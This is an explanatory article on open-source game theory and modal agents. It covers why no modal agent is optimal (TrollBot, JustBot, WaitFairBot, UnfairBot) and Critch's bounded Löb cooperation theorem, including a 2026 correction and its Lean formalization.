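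If you care enough about a CooperateBot's welfare, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Row values each of Column's points at w of Row's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w to Row and defecting is worth 3, so cooperating is better if w is more than one half. The threshold is the same against a defector, where cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. PrudentBot's defection is right only if the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. That answers the worry about exploiting trusting people, but it also means that we can't use PrudentBot as a guide to how to treat them.

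### Opponents that check how you treated CooperateBot

A harder objection is that someone may punish you for exploiting CooperateBot. A comment on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues describes a series of programs called PsTitTatBots. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent playing against the level below and copies the opponent's move.

PrudentBot gets 3 points against level 0. Level 1 defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and so on up the series, so PrudentBot gets 1 point from every later level. FairBot gets 2 points from every level, including level 0. With one opponent from each of levels 0 and 1, FairBot and PrudentBot tie on 4 points, and each further level puts FairBot another point ahead.

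Defecting only against CooperateBot and cooperating with the rest doesn't fully fix this. It gains a point at level 0 but scores 0 instead of 2 at level 1. Whichever level you exploit, the next one up defects against you, so exploitation is worthwhile only where you expect the next level to be rare. One commenter therefore suggested cooperating with most levels and defecting against the one you think is the highest in the population.

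LaVictoire accepted the example, but was happy to defect against the whole series unless the higher levels were more common than CooperateBots, which occur naturally. With the payoffs used here, this is about the right threshold. Compared with mutual cooperation, PrudentBot gains 1 point by exploiting a CooperateBot and loses 1 point when a punisher defects. The answer therefore depends on how many of each there are, which may differ between a forest and a tournament.

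Oesterheld argued in the interview with Filan that there is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, but that a CooperateBot submitted by somebody who knows the theory may be bait. That player could choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks how you treat the second, and so on. Your program can't distinguish the real match from a simulation run by a later program in the series, so it may do better to cooperate with all of them.

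Filan wasn't convinced, because objects far outnumber agents and people who enter real tournaments do submit naive programs. Oesterheld agreed that in a tournament one should mostly try to exploit CooperateBots, guessing that perhaps 30 per cent of entries would be fundamentally broken and that very few would be elaborate traps. (The 2013 LessWrong tournament gives some evidence on what entrants do.) A program could try to judge whether its opponent was written by a strategist, and exploit it only if it wasn't. But Filan pointed out that different programmers would write this check differently, and that every extra check makes it harder for others to prove things about a program.

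### Whether a population of PrudentBots would last

Another 2013 commenter thought PrudentBot cooperates too much. In a population where programs reproduce according to their scores, PrudentBots and FairBots all get 2 points from each other, so FairBots can replace PrudentBots by chance. Once the PrudentBots are gone, no program punishes CooperateBots, so they can spread by chance too. DefectBots then appear, exploit the CooperateBots and take over. CliqueBots don't have this problem, because they defect against every mutant.

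One can check this for a population that contains only these four programs. Let p, f, c and d be the shares of PrudentBots, FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. If everyone plays everyone, the average scores are:

| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 2p + 2f + 3c + d |
| FairBot | 2p + 2f + 2c + d |
| CooperateBot | 2f + 2c |
| DefectBot | p + f + 3c + d |

The drift that the commenter described is possible. PrudentBot and FairBot score the same when there are no CooperateBots. FairBot and CooperateBot score the same when there are no PrudentBots or DefectBots. Once CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, DefectBots do better than both.

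But PrudentBot beats FairBot by c, so it gains on FairBot as soon as any CooperateBots appear, as another reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues had expected. It also beats DefectBot by p + f. Even in a population almost entirely of DefectBots, a few PrudentBots would do slightly better than the rest, because they get 2 points when they meet each other. The collapse can therefore happen only if PrudentBots die out and do not come back. That could easily happen if mutations are random, since a random change is much more likely to break a theorem prover than to create one. It is less of a worry if people write the programs and can submit PrudentBot again. CliqueBots, meanwhile, are stable because they compare program texts, but this also makes two different cliques defect against each other.

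### What the DefectBot test misses

Tit-for-tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, also cooperates with CooperateBot forever, yet Oesterheld noted that everyone still considers it reasonable. A player who suspects that the opponent is a CooperateBot can test this by defecting in, for example, round 20. A program that plays only a single round can't run this test, so it has to work out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. If the program is in fact going to cooperate, the premise that it defects is false, and in a proof-based setting any conclusion follows from a false premise.

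PrudentBot avoids the difficulty by checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot, a different program that really does defect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld called this "hacky", and Filan called it the wrong counterfactual. It is easy to construct opponents for which this check gives the wrong answer. One such opponent follows FairBot's rule, except that it cooperates with DefectBot's exact text. PrudentBot and this program defect against each other and get 1 point each, whereas FairBot would have got 2 against it. Another opponent cooperates with everyone except DefectBot. It passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2 points when it could safely have defected and got 3.

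LaVictoire knew that PrudentBot makes mistakes of both kinds, but argued that it makes them only against complicated agents that nobody would realistically submit, whereas FairBot makes a mistake against one of the two simplest possible programs.

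## Why no modal agent is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does badly against a few complicated opponents, and one might hope that a cleverer program would do well against all of them. No program can. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent Y that cooperates with everything except X:

Y(Z) = C if and only if Z ≠ X.

For any program X, there is a program Y that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with everything else. X gets at most 1 point against Y, while every other program gets at least 2 and DefectBot gets 3. If X is DefectBot, a copy of DefectBot with an extra space in its code gets 3. A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues described the reverse, a program called ServantOfX that cooperates only with X's exact text. In a tournament full of ServantOfX programs, X beats PrudentBot no matter how poor a strategy X is.

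Barasz and colleagues relate this to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning about games between Turing machines (idealised computers) that can read each other's code. Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) considers two players who each choose their move with an algorithm that both know. An algorithm can play rationally if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is also rational, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

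The opponent Y has to recognise X's text, which no modal agent can do, because a modal agent responds only to what PA can prove about its opponent's behaviour. So the argument leaves open whether some modal agent is best against all other *modal agents*. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to any modal agent being best in this sense, and a reader of their announcement found a fourth.

### TrollBot

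TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

[TrollBot(X)] ↔ □[X(DefectBot)].

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it and both get 2 points. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot only at world 0 of the chain, so for both of them TrollBot's formula is equivalent to □□⊥, which is false. TrollBot therefore defects against them, they defect too, and each player gets 1 point. PA proves nothing false, so TrollBot defects against any program that defects against DefectBot, and that program gets at most 1 point.

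Arbital's *Modal combat* lists three things one might want from an ideal player. It should be unexploitable, it should reach mutual cooperation whenever that is possible, and it should exploit its opponent whenever that is possible. TrollBot shows that no player can meet even the first two. Mutual cooperation with TrollBot is possible, since CooperateBot achieves it, but the price is to cooperate with DefectBot and get 0 points there. (The article leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It doesn't, because TrollBot's action against DefectBot is □⊥, and its action against its own copy is therefore □□⊥.)

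TrollBot is one example of a general result, which Barasz and colleagues state without proof. If two modal agents X and Y ever act differently against a modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. The chain of worlds provides a short proof:

1. Let W be a modal agent with which X cooperates and Y doesn't.
2. Both actions are formulas without letters, so from some world n onwards they have their real values.
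3. Let Z cooperate with an opponent if and only if PA+n proves that the opponent cooperates with W.
4. PA+n proves this of X. It can't prove it of Y, because it isn't true. So Z cooperates with X and defects against Y.

X gets at least 2 points from Z, and Y gets at most 1. If Z instead looks for a proof that the opponent *defects* against W, it cooperates with Y and defects against X. The same argument applies if Y, rather than X, cooperates with W. So whenever two modal agents behave differently, each does better than the other against some opponent.

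Arbital's article is wrong that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, at least if that means doing as well or better against every modal agent. One counterexample is an agent, here called the protector, that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. (It resembles level 1 of the PsTitTatBots, with a proof in place of the simulation.) FairBot gets 2 points against the protector, while PrudentBot gets 1.

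### Leaving out the trolls

Nobody trying to win would submit TrollBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect one to arise naturally either, and they consider PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents a player is likely to meet. They wanted a formal version of this argument. When a reader of the announcement asked for a rule that would let a player ignore TrollBots, LaVictoire replied that the group had worked on it for a while without finding a satisfactory one.

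One suggestion was to let programs reproduce according to their scores and ignore those that die out. In a population of PrudentBots, CooperateBots, DefectBots and TrollBots, the TrollBots gradually disappear. PrudentBot's average score is higher than TrollBot's by p + c, where p is the share of PrudentBots and c is the share of CooperateBots, because PrudentBot gets 2 points against a PrudentBot while TrollBot gets 1, and 3 points against a CooperateBot while TrollBot gets 2.

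The protector is harder to dismiss. It cooperates with its own copies, so a PrudentBot that arrives in a population of protectors gets 1 point a match while they get 2 from each other. Another reader proposed calling a program a troll if it can't survive alongside only its own copies, CooperateBots and DefectBots. But in such a population the protector gets exactly the scores that FairBot would get in its place, so this test can't reject one without rejecting the other. (One program that does well against protectors is TrollBot, which gets 3 points from each of them.)

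Another reader thought the question was entirely empirical. People from different cultures find different strategies unfair, often for arbitrary reasons, and an unfamiliar group of minds might punish a strategy for no reason an outsider could see. A player would then have to find out which punishers exist.

Another commenter suggested ranking agents by their average score against opponents drawn at random, with shorter programs more likely. Any such rule gives a definite standard, but the winner depends on which rule is chosen. Favoring short programs also doesn't remove the trolls, since TrollBot's formula is shorter than PrudentBot's.

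### JustBot

Perhaps a player shouldn't worry about punishment at all, and should only be expected to make the right move in each match, given how that opponent will respond. JustBot is a problem even for this standard. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*:

[JustBot(X)] ↔ □[X(FairBot)].

The right-hand side is the same as in FairBot's definition, so the two programs take the same action against every opponent, but an opponent may treat them differently. FairBot looks for a proof about how the opponent treats FairBot itself. JustBot has FairBot's code written into it, so it looks for the same proof and never checks how the opponent treats JustBot.

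A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else exploits JustBot. FairBot proves that the program cooperates with it, so both cooperate and get 2 points each. JustBot also proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates, but the program defects against it and gets 3 points.

The program that checks the text gets 5 points in total against FairBot and JustBot, but a modal agent can get at most 4. FairBot and JustBot are behaviourally equivalent, so a modal agent takes the same action against both and gets the same score from each. That score can't be 3, because FairBot is unexploitable, so it is at most 2.

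This shows that a standard based only on matches between modal agents overlooks a serious fault. It doesn't show that one modal agent fails where another succeeds, since they all fail together. Judged only by such matches, JustBot is as safe as FairBot, although a few lines of ordinary code can exploit JustBot.

### WaitFairBot

WaitFairBot_K is a family of agents, one for each number K. Each is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K and also requires PA+K to be consistent:

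[WaitFairBot_K(X)] ↔ ¬□…□⊥ ∧ □(¬□…□⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_K)]),

with K + 1 boxes in front of the first ⊥ and K in front of the second. WaitFairBot_0 is the cautious FairBot. Since PA+K is consistent, the extra requirement makes no difference to what WaitFairBot_K does once PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. But it means that a proof of WaitFairBot_K's cooperation always needs a system stronger than PA+K.

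On the chain of worlds, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K. At each later world, it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at every world from K up to the one just below. It therefore behaves exactly like DefectBot up to world K, so an agent that settles on defecting against DefectBot too early also settles on defecting against WaitFairBot_K.

The table follows a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. In the last two columns its own move comes first.

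| World | Against DefectBot | Against WaitFairBot_0 | Against WaitFairBot_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C | C, C | C, D |
| 2 | D | C, C | D, D |
| 3 | D | C, C | D, D |
| 4 | D | C, C | D, D |

WaitFairBot_0 starts cooperating at world 1, early enough that both players cooperate from then on. WaitFairBot_2 is still defecting at world 2, when the FairBot starts to defect. At world 3, WaitFairBot_2 checks the FairBot's move at world 2, finds a defection, and never cooperates.

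Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent which defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it took up too much room, but a footnote outlines it. Filled in, the argument for a modal agent X runs like this:

1. X really does defect against DefectBot, so there is some n such that X defects against it at every world from n onwards. Choose any K that is at least n.
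2. At worlds 0 to K, WaitFairBot_K acts like DefectBot, both against X and against any third parties that X's formula mentions.
3. X's action at a world depends only on what happened at lower worlds. So at world K, X does to WaitFairBot_K what it does to DefectBot, which is to defect.
4. From world K + 1 onwards, WaitFairBot_K requires X to have cooperated at world K. X didn't, so WaitFairBot_K defects at every world.

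The footnote's claim that X defects too isn't always true. One counterexample is the agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot. But WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot from world K + 1 onwards, so PA doesn't prove that it defects, and the agent cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. By the argument above, WaitFairBot_K defects, and the agent gets 0 points. The claim about mutual cooperation still holds, but the outcome can be worse for X than mutual defection.

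For any particular K, a FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) solves the problem, but it fails against WaitFairBots with larger K. Raising the level again only moves the problem to a still larger K, much as with Howard's programs that simulate each other for N steps. CooperateBot reaches mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot, but only because it cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot.

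A commenter on the announcement suggested cooperating by default with very long programs when the proof search fails, worrying that defecting in that case amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than oneself. LaVictoire answered that cooperating by default would reward programs for being unpredictable and then defecting. LaVictoire described the policy instead as defecting against anyone who won't let you work out how they will respond to you, and argued that a powerful reasoner doesn't have to be slow. The modified FairBot used by Masquerade can search far up the tower, but it acts on the first proof it finds, so PrudentBot and the ordinary FairBot can both predict its cooperation without searching that far.

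### Counting only fair opponents

The opponent that cooperates with everyone except X seems unfair, and decision theorists face the same complaint about their own test cases. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan imagines somebody who works out which decision theory you use, punches you if it is the wrong one, and gives you a million dollars otherwise. Every theory fails some test of this kind. People usually call such tests unfair but can't say exactly what a fair one would be.

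Oesterheld thinks most people would agree on one condition, that the result should depend on how you behave and not on how you reach your decisions. For programs, this condition excludes ServantOfX and every other opponent that checks for a particular text. Oesterheld added that he didn't think this condition was enough, and TrollBot illustrates why. Like every modal agent, TrollBot meets the condition because it treats any two behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, but it responds to how its opponent behaves against DefectBot rather than against TrollBot itself.

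A stricter condition would count only opponents whose actions depend solely on what an agent does against them. The modal agents that meet this condition are those of rank 0, whose formulas mention no third parties. This excludes TrollBot, the protector and JustBot, but not WaitFairBot_K, which considers only its opponent's action against itself.

It also allows in UnfairBot, the fourth obstacle. UnfairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X defects against it:

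[UnfairBot(X)] ↔ □¬[X(UnfairBot)].

DefectBot scores 3 points against UnfairBot, and FairBot scores 2 against another FairBot. But no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, as a commenter on the announcement proved. FairBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with it, and UnfairBot only with agents that provably defect against it. A modal agent can't meet both conditions, because at world 0 it takes the same action against every opponent.

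The program that checks for FairBot's exact text gets 2 points from FairBot and 3 from UnfairBot, a total of 5, while no modal agent can get more than 4. Another commenter proposed a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that defect against DefectBot. Someone replied that this program isn't modal, since it depends directly on an action instead of on a proof. It also fails against FairBot. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it can't prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot therefore defects, and the program cooperates and gets 0.

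So two obstacles remain even under the strict condition. UnfairBot is a strange opponent, but it is hard to call it unfair in the required sense, because its move depends only on what PA can prove about your move against it.

### A result for single-player problems

Later work found a positive result by having the agent face a decision problem instead of an opponent. A decision problem is a rule that assigns an outcome to what the agent does. It is *provably extensional* if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This formalises the idea that only behaviour should matter.

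*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* concerns modal UDT, an agent that looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then the second best, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds one. Modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival on a given problem under these conditions:

- the rival is also definable in provability logic, and responds to the problem only through what is provable about it;
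- the problem is provably extensional;
- modal UDT searches in PA plus axioms that are true;
- those axioms are enough to prove which action the rival takes on this problem and which outcome it gets.

Suppose the rival takes action a and gets outcome o. Because the problem is extensional, modal UDT can prove that it would also get o by taking a. It either reaches this proof and gets o, or first finds a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good. Because the axioms are true, it gets that outcome. A comment on the post simplifies the last condition: for each problem and rival, some level of the tower of consistency axioms is strong enough, so no special axioms are needed.

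The level needed depends on the problem, and no single level is enough for all of them. For any fixed version of modal UDT, there is a provably extensional problem that computes what that version will do and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else. A stronger version can solve that problem but fails on another one constructed in the same way, so the same kind of ladder appears here as with WaitFairBot.

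The result also has little bearing on matches between modal agents. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot but not with the agent ¬□⊥, although both always cooperate. Two agents can therefore take the same action against FairBot and get different scores, so playing FairBot isn't an extensional problem. A modal opponent responds only to what is provable about your action, not to the action itself. As a result, the only rank-0 opponents that meet the condition are those that act the same way whatever you do, and the best move against them is to defect.

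### The criterion nobody has found

These arguments show that no modal agent does at least as well as every other against all modal opponents, but they don't rule out every weaker standard of optimality. The first open problem Barasz and colleagues list is to find a natural, nontrivial definition of optimality that some modal agent meets. They wanted the definition to match their intuitions about correct decisions, which they admitted they had not formalized.

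They also suggested going slightly beyond modal agents by allowing statements about all agents at once. Their example is an agent that cooperates with Y if some formal system proves both that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable, given the consistency of some other system. This agent could treat FairBot and JustBot differently, because only FairBot is unexploitable, and it would defect against CooperateBot without referring to DefectBot. But the easy method of calculating matches would no longer apply, and LaVictoire expected that new obstacles might replace the old ones.

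Arbital's article ends with a more pessimistic unsigned note. Its writer thought the evidence suggested that modal combat has no deeply useful form of optimality, and had turned to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time.

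## Cooperation when proof searches are limited in length

Modal agents have unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real computer has. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with limited searches to behave the same way, but they didn't work any out. Andrew Critch worked out the limited versions of FairBot and similar programs. He gave the main theorem in a preprint (Critch, 2016), and the journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

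### A search that has to stop

FairBot_k is FairBot with a limit of k symbols on the proofs it considers:

```
FairBot_k(X):
    if PA has a proof of at most k symbols that X(FairBot_k) = C then return C
    else return D
```

The program always stops because there are only finitely many strings of up to k symbols. The simple search that Critch and colleagues wrote in Python goes through all of them in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of 1,000 symbols, there are about 10^2000 strings, which is far too many to search in practice.

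FairBot_k is unexploitable at every limit, for the same reason that FairBot is. A limit that is too small only makes it miss chances to cooperate.

There is good reason to expect two copies of FairBot_k to miss the proof that they cooperate. The surest way to prove what FairBot_k will do is to write out its whole search, but this takes far more than k symbols, since the search goes through every string of that length. A proof short enough for FairBot_k to find therefore has to establish the result of a search much longer than itself. The proof from Löb's theorem does this, but each of its steps adds symbols, and nothing so far guarantees that the total stays below k. Raising k doesn't obviously help, because the statement to be proved is then about a different program, FairBot_(k+1).

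This statement only has to mention k, though, and writing down a number takes few symbols. A limit of a billion has 30 binary digits, and in general k has about lg k digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. If everything else in the proof stays the same as k rises, the proof grows much more slowly than the limit, so it fits once k is large enough.

### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let S be the proof system that the programs use, such as PA or an extension of it, and write □_n φ for "S has a proof of φ with at most n symbols". S can prove □_n φ → φ without proving φ, so Löb's theorem becomes false if □ is simply replaced with □_n. For any fixed n, S can prove, by checking every string of up to n symbols, that none of them is a proof of a contradiction. S therefore proves □_n ⊥ → ⊥, but if S is consistent, it does not prove ⊥.

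Critch's theorem avoids this by dealing with a whole family of statements at once, one for each k:

> Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose that, for some number k₁, S proves "for every k > k₁, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k]". Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves "for every k > k₂, p[k]".

The assumption and the conclusion are each about a single proof that covers every large k. Checking strings case by case doesn't produce such a proof, since each new k needs a longer check.

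The proof system has to meet four conditions:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in roughly lg k symbols. PA's textbook notation, which writes 5 as SSSSS0, fails this condition, because a sentence that mentions k would already have more than k symbols.
- S allows a proof to introduce abbreviations and expand them later.
- S can check its own proofs at a limited cost. For any proof of n symbols, there is a second proof of at most e(n) symbols which verifies that the first one is valid.

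Critch allows e, the work needed to check a proof, to be any increasing computable function of the proof's length. Critch and colleagues assume that e is linear, so the work is at most a fixed multiple of the length. They consider this realistic for actual proof systems.

"Fast enough" means that, for every constant c, f(k) is greater than e(c × lg k) from some k onwards. If e is linear, f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, and f(k) = k easily does. The 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues defines this condition with "some positive constant", but it must hold for every constant. With a small enough constant, f(k) could be too small for a proof of f(k) symbols to contain the number k. Then □_f(k) p[k] would be false for every formula p that mentions k, and the theorem's assumption would hold even for a false p.

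### What each step of the proof costs

The proof follows the unbounded one but also keeps track of proof lengths. It is easiest to understand when f(k) = k and e is linear. It needs a second, smaller limit well above lg k and well below k, such as √k.

By a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable, there is a formula L[k] for which S proves, for every k,

L[k] ↔ (□_√k L[k] → p[k]).

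In words, L[k] is equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p[k]". This step uses the first condition on S, because S must be able to express bounded provability and the limits.

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols. By the definition of L[k], it can be extended to a proof of □_√k L[k] → p[k]. The extension costs some multiple of lg k symbols, because S proves the definition once for all k and then only has to insert the particular number. This uses the compact notation for numbers.
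2. S can also check the supposed proof of L[k], which gives a proof of □_√k L[k]. By the condition on checking, this takes at most a fixed multiple of √k symbols.
3. Joining the two gives a proof of p[k]. Its length is a multiple of √k plus a multiple of lg k, which is below k once k is large enough. So for large k, □_√k L[k] → □_k p[k]. This is the first use of the growth condition.
4. By assumption, □_k p[k] → p[k]. Therefore □_√k L[k] → p[k] for every large k.
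5. The statement in step 4 is the one to which L[k] is equivalent. So S has now proved L[k] for every large k.
6. The proof in step 5 is one fixed proof. Applying it to a particular k costs only a multiple of lg k more, and √k eventually exceeds this total. So for large k, L[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols, and S can prove that it does. This is the second use of the growth condition.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give p[k] for every large k.

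To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot_k, let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so p[k] is true. S can prove this implication from the code for all k at once. By the theorem, S then proves p[k] for every k above some k₂. The proof for a particular k again has a fixed length plus a multiple of lg k, so if k is large enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

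### A gap found in 2026

All of these steps have to take place inside S, so S must be able to prove that the proof in step 3 has fewer than k symbols, for every large k. The published growth condition leaves a gap because it covers only how fast f actually grows, not what S can prove about that growth.

A small example shows that the gap is real. Let p[k] be "no number up to k is the code of a proof of a contradiction in S", and define f(k) as k if p[k] is true and 0 if it is false. S is consistent, so p[k] is always true and f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. S can also prove □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for every k, because if p[k] were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. By the theorem, S would then prove that p[k] holds for every large k, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem rules this out. Step 3 fails inside S because S can't prove that this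 f keeps growing.

Seven years after the journal published Critch's proof, an AI model found a gap in it and proposed a repair. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, had asked the OpenAI model GPT 5.6 Sol to audit a long list of open problems, and the model found the gap while checking one about the lengths of Löbian proofs (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026.

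Levine refers to the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, but doesn't spell out the gap or the repair. The phrase almost certainly means that S must itself prove that f outgrows the proof lengths involved in the argument. Adding this to the hypothesis rules out the example above and makes the seven steps valid.

The correction matters little for FairBot_k, whose limit is k, because any reasonable system can prove that k eventually exceeds any constant multiple of √k. The effort of checking proofs in step 2 is harder to handle, since S has to prove a bound on it for all proofs at once. In September 2026, Levine still listed an open task: establishing internal domination for a specific system and coding, then using "the repaired cooperation argument" to calculate how large k has to be.

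Two months later, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the bound for one concrete system. Their S is PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D, and proof length is counted in symbols. Their bound on checking a proof is a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, so doubling the length could multiply the bound by about 65,000. This is weaker than the bound Critch and colleagues had assumed, which was a fixed multiple of the proof's length.

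This is still good enough, because the argument only requires checking very short proofs. The limit of √k used in the example above is too large, since its 16th power is k^8, but a smaller limit such as (lg k)² works. Its 16th power is (lg k)^32, which is less than k once k is large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole argument in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 are for the bound on the work needed for checking. According to Levine, an earlier version by the same group covered only a proof calculus made for the purpose. For the November system, the proof that two FairBot_k's cooperate no longer depends on any unproved assumption about S. Anyone using a different system still has to show that it can check its own proofs efficiently enough.

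### Partners with different limits

Two people who write their programs separately are unlikely to choose the same limit. Critch therefore proves a more general result, which requires a slightly more generous FairBot.

If each FairBot's proof search has a fixed length limit k, two FairBots with different limits may fail to cooperate. Suppose one has a limit of a million symbols and the other has a limit so large that writing it in binary takes more than a million digits. To cooperate, the first has to prove a statement that includes the second's code, which contains that number. The statement alone is longer than the first FairBot's limit, so the first defects, and the second therefore defects too.

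Critch solves this by letting the program search for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The limit becomes k + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code and G is a function chosen in advance. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if S proves that it cooperates with X whenever there is a proof, within this limit, that X cooperates with A_k. FairBot_k with the extended limit is G-fair, and so is any other program that S proves will cooperate when such a proof exists, whatever it does otherwise.

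The theorem is that if A and B are both G-fair, and G grows fast enough, then A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both large enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Let p[k] be "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k".
2. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, and pick any m and n above k. Inserting these two numbers gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate. It costs an extra multiple of lg m + lg n symbols.
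3. B_n can search up to n symbols, plus the allowance for A_m's code. The proof of p[k] uses less than half of n. The rest easily covers the cost of writing n, and the allowance covers the cost of writing m, because m appears in A_m's code.
4. B_n therefore finds the proof that A_m cooperates, and cooperates. By the same reasoning, so does A_m.
5. So a proof of p[k] with at most k/2 symbols makes p[k] true, and the parametric theorem gives p[k] for every large k.

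As with the unbounded FairBot, the programs may differ in language and layout. But each must be legible, meaning that its opponent can prove, within the opponent's own limit on proof length, that it cooperates. Critch and colleagues point out that a FairBot defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. They ask under what conditions a population containing FairBots would evolve until every program in it rewards legible cooperation.

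### DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that check conditionals

The 2022 paper uses the flat limit, so its DUPOC(k) is FairBot_k, and its CUPOD(k) is CUPOD with searches of at most k symbols. The parametric theorem directly implies that two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, but only when k is large enough. Critch and colleagues ask their readers what two CUPODs do when k = 10^12, but the theorem doesn't show that 10^12 is large enough.

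They also considered whether the result depends on logic being yes-or-no. In a probabilistic version of DUPOC, the program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.95, this lower bound is 90 per cent, or slightly more if their random choices are independent.

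DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues define another program, CIMCIC, with a weaker condition. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k, which may be surprising because each is prepared to cooperate only if the other will. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other for large k.

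The unbounded theory explains why, because without a length limit CIMCIC and FairBot are the same agent. CIMCIC's rule is C ↔ □(C → O), where C stands for CIMCIC's cooperation and O for its opponent's. By the fixed-point theorem, the solution is C ↔ □O, which is FairBot's rule.

DIMCID looks just as reasonable. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues gave it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong, and that for large k DIMCID defects against everyone:

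1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first half is provably false, and a false premise implies anything.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So a proof that DIMCID defects makes it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it does defect.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's code, so it also settles one of the ten open problems in the 2022 paper, the outcome of DUPOC against DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DUPOC therefore defects too.

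### Proving that a search will fail

Löb's theorem helps when a program acts because it finds a proof, but not when one program has to predict that another will find none. This is why Critch and colleagues could only conjecture that DUPOC exploits CUPOD when both have the same limit on proof length.

Critch and colleagues explain why a symmetry argument doesn't quite settle what CUPOD and DUPOC do against each other. The argument is that CUPOD's code is DUPOC's with C and D exchanged, so the two programs ought to do opposite things, and since DUPOC can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects. But the letters are exchanged only in the programs, not in the proof checker they both use. If S happens to have shorter proofs about one action than about the other, one program's search might succeed where the other's corresponding search fails.

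Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by choosing a system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that one action symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. In this system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, as conjectured, at every limit instead of only at large ones. The proof doesn't cover systems without this symmetry.

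The result also requires the two limits to be equal. If CUPOD's limit were long enough to write out DUPOC's whole failed search, CUPOD would find a proof that DUPOC defects, and would defect too. In the unbounded theory, CUPOD can't protect itself this way, and FairBot always exploits it.

In most matches there is no symmetry to exploit. When a search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, S can always prove that it fails by checking every string up to that length. But this proof may be too long for an opponent whose own limit is k, and sometimes it has to be. One example is a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So there is no such proof and the program defects, which means that "this program defects" is true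 but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

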